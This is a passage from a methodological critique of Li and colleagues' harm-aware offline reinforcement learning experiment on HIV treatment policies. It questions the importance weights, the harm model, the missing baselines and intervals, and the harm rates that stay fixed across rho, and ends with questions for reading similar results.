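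A further weakness is that Li and colleagues describe estimating the probability p as each action's share of all records, although the formula allows p to depend on the patient's state. For a policy that always chooses the same action, every matching record then has the same weight, and the estimate is a plain average over those records. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients whose virus is already suppressed, the drug will look better than it is. Weights based on the patient's state would correct for this. Such an error could account for some of the apparent gain over past treatment.

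Rare actions could also dominate the average. If doctors had chosen the base combination and the NNRTI independently, action 2 would make up about 1% of records. Each of those records would then have a weight of about 94, compared with 1.2 for action 1. Li and colleagues do not report an effective sample size or how often each policy chooses each action.

### A harm rate from a fitted model

The harm column shows the average predicted harm rate relative to action 0, weighted in the same way as the outcome. Li and colleagues do not describe a separate harm model for the evaluation, so the reduction in harm may partly reflect the model's errors.

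The predictions for action 0 may be especially weak. Li and colleagues use "all remaining patient characteristics" as the state. If these include the other drugs in the data, many patients will have a state in which action 0 almost never occurs. For example, Kuo and colleagues explain that a patient who takes an NNRTI does not need an integrase inhibitor, another type of HIV drug. The model must therefore extrapolate from other patients to predict how a patient on an integrase inhibitor would do under action 0, which adds an NNRTI.

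Li and colleagues also do not specify which month's test results determine the outcome. If they calculated it from the same viral load and CD4 count that appear in the state, the choice of drug could not affect it, and all of the estimated harm would be model error. Using the next month's results would avoid this problem.

Even a correct harm rate would be hard to interpret, because it treats a tiny fall in CD4 count the same as the return of detectable virus. Suppose the virus is undetectable in 90% of months under the chosen action and 80% under the reference, independently. Suppose also that when both actions give the same viral result, the patient is equally likely to score slightly better or slightly worse under the chosen action. The harm rate is then 45%, but in only 8% of months is the virus detectable under the chosen action when it would have been undetectable under the reference.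 A reduction from 0.268 to 0.081 could therefore come mostly from preventing serious losses or mostly from preventing trivial ones.

### Missing comparisons and intervals

Li and colleagues do not report the result of always taking action 0. That policy has a harm rate of zero by definition, and with their weights its estimated outcome is the average recorded outcome in months when patients received action 0.

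This figure could change the interpretation of the whole table. Suppose a clinic assigned 30% of patients to the harm-unaware policy and the rest to action 0. The harm rate would be about 0.080, just below the 0.081 of the harm-aware policy at β = 5 and ρ = 0. If action 0 averaged more than about 4.70 points, the mixture would also have a better outcome than the harm-aware policy, without any harm-aware training. The threshold is 4.71 at β = 3 and 4.79 at β = 7.

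The HIV results also have no confidence intervals, and Li and colleagues describe no repeated training runs or held-out patients for this experiment. The paper reports no significance test, though the asterisks beside the harm-aware figures could be mistaken for marks of one. At β = 3, the outcome is 5.324 at ρ = 0, 5.317 at ρ = 0.5 and 5.701 at ρ = 1. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the outcome is higher at ρ = 1 because of ρ or because of chance in training.

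Parbhoo and colleagues tested their policies on 3,000 held-out patients, using three estimators and reporting standard deviations. Their long-term policy scored 9.48 by the doubly robust method, 6.74 by weighted importance sampling and 5.42 by ordinary importance sampling. These estimates differed by up to 4.06 points, which is a good reason not to rely on one estimator.

### Harm rates that do not change with ρ

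The harm-unaware, random and behaviour policies have harm rates of 0.268, 0.339 and 0.383 at every value of ρ. Their outcomes should stay the same, because neither their training nor the outcome estimate uses ρ, but their harm rates should generally change with ρ. For example, in a single state where the two outcomes have equal spread, a harm rate of 0.268 at ρ = 0 would fall to 0.19 at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at ρ = 1.

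There are several possible explanations:

- Li and colleagues calculated these three harm rates once, at a single value of ρ, and repeated them in every row.
- They varied ρ only in training and evaluated all the policies, including the harm-aware ones, at one fixed value.
- The fitted scatter for action 0 was close to zero, in which case ρ has almost no effect on the formula.
- Harm rose in some states and fell in others by amounts that cancelled out.
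- The code or the table contains an error.

The explanation affects how to read the other results. If Li and colleagues evaluated every policy at one value of ρ, the harm rates are comparable, but the table shows only how ρ affects training. If they evaluated the harm-aware policies at each row's own ρ and the others at a single value, some of the percentage reductions compare harm rates calculated under different assumed values of ρ.

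### What the experiment supports

Penalising estimated harm produced policies that, in the recorded situations, chose actions with a lower estimated risk of an immediately worse score than action 0. The estimated monthly score also fell, and both changes occurred in all nine combinations of β and ρ. This is useful evidence that the penalty influences training in the intended direction on this dataset, but it does not establish that the policies would harm fewer people with HIV.

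Li and colleagues deserve credit for varying both β and ρ, which many researchers would have fixed at convenient values. They also report outcome and harm separately, so readers can calculate the loss of outcome and see that the harm rates do not change.

Li and colleagues could make some improvements with only the existing data and code. They could add the policy that always takes action 0, name the drugs in each group, and report how often each policy chooses each action. They could also evaluate every policy at every value of ρ and report how large the losses are as well as how often they occur. Finally, they could train on some patients and test on others, with several runs and resampling by patient, to get intervals for the differences.

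A second group of analyses would address the estimates themselves. A behaviour model that depends on the patient's state would correct the weights, and fitted Q-evaluation would account for later months. Measuring harm with a separately fitted model would test whether the reduction depends on the original harm model. Repeating the experiment on the second version of the synthetic data would show whether the result depends on the generator. Using the original EuResist records would be most informative, because they come from real patients and include the resistance mutations missing from Health Gym.

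### Questions for reading a similar result

1. Do the data come from real patients, synthetic patients or a simulator, and has anyone checked the treatment effects in them?
2. Which benefits and side effects does the outcome include, and over what period?
3. What is the reference action, and how often does it occur among patients like those the policy would treat?
4. Does the harm figure count decisions or people, and does it include trivial losses?
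5. Does the estimate follow the new policy over time, or does it change one decision at a time?
6. Did the same model set the penalty and measure the harm, and how much does the result depend on the assumed outcome correlation?
7. Does the policy do better than always taking the reference action, or than a mixture of that and the harm-unaware policy?
8. Are there intervals for the changes in return and harm, based on new patients and repeated training?
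9. How large is the loss of return in terms that a patient or doctor would recognise?
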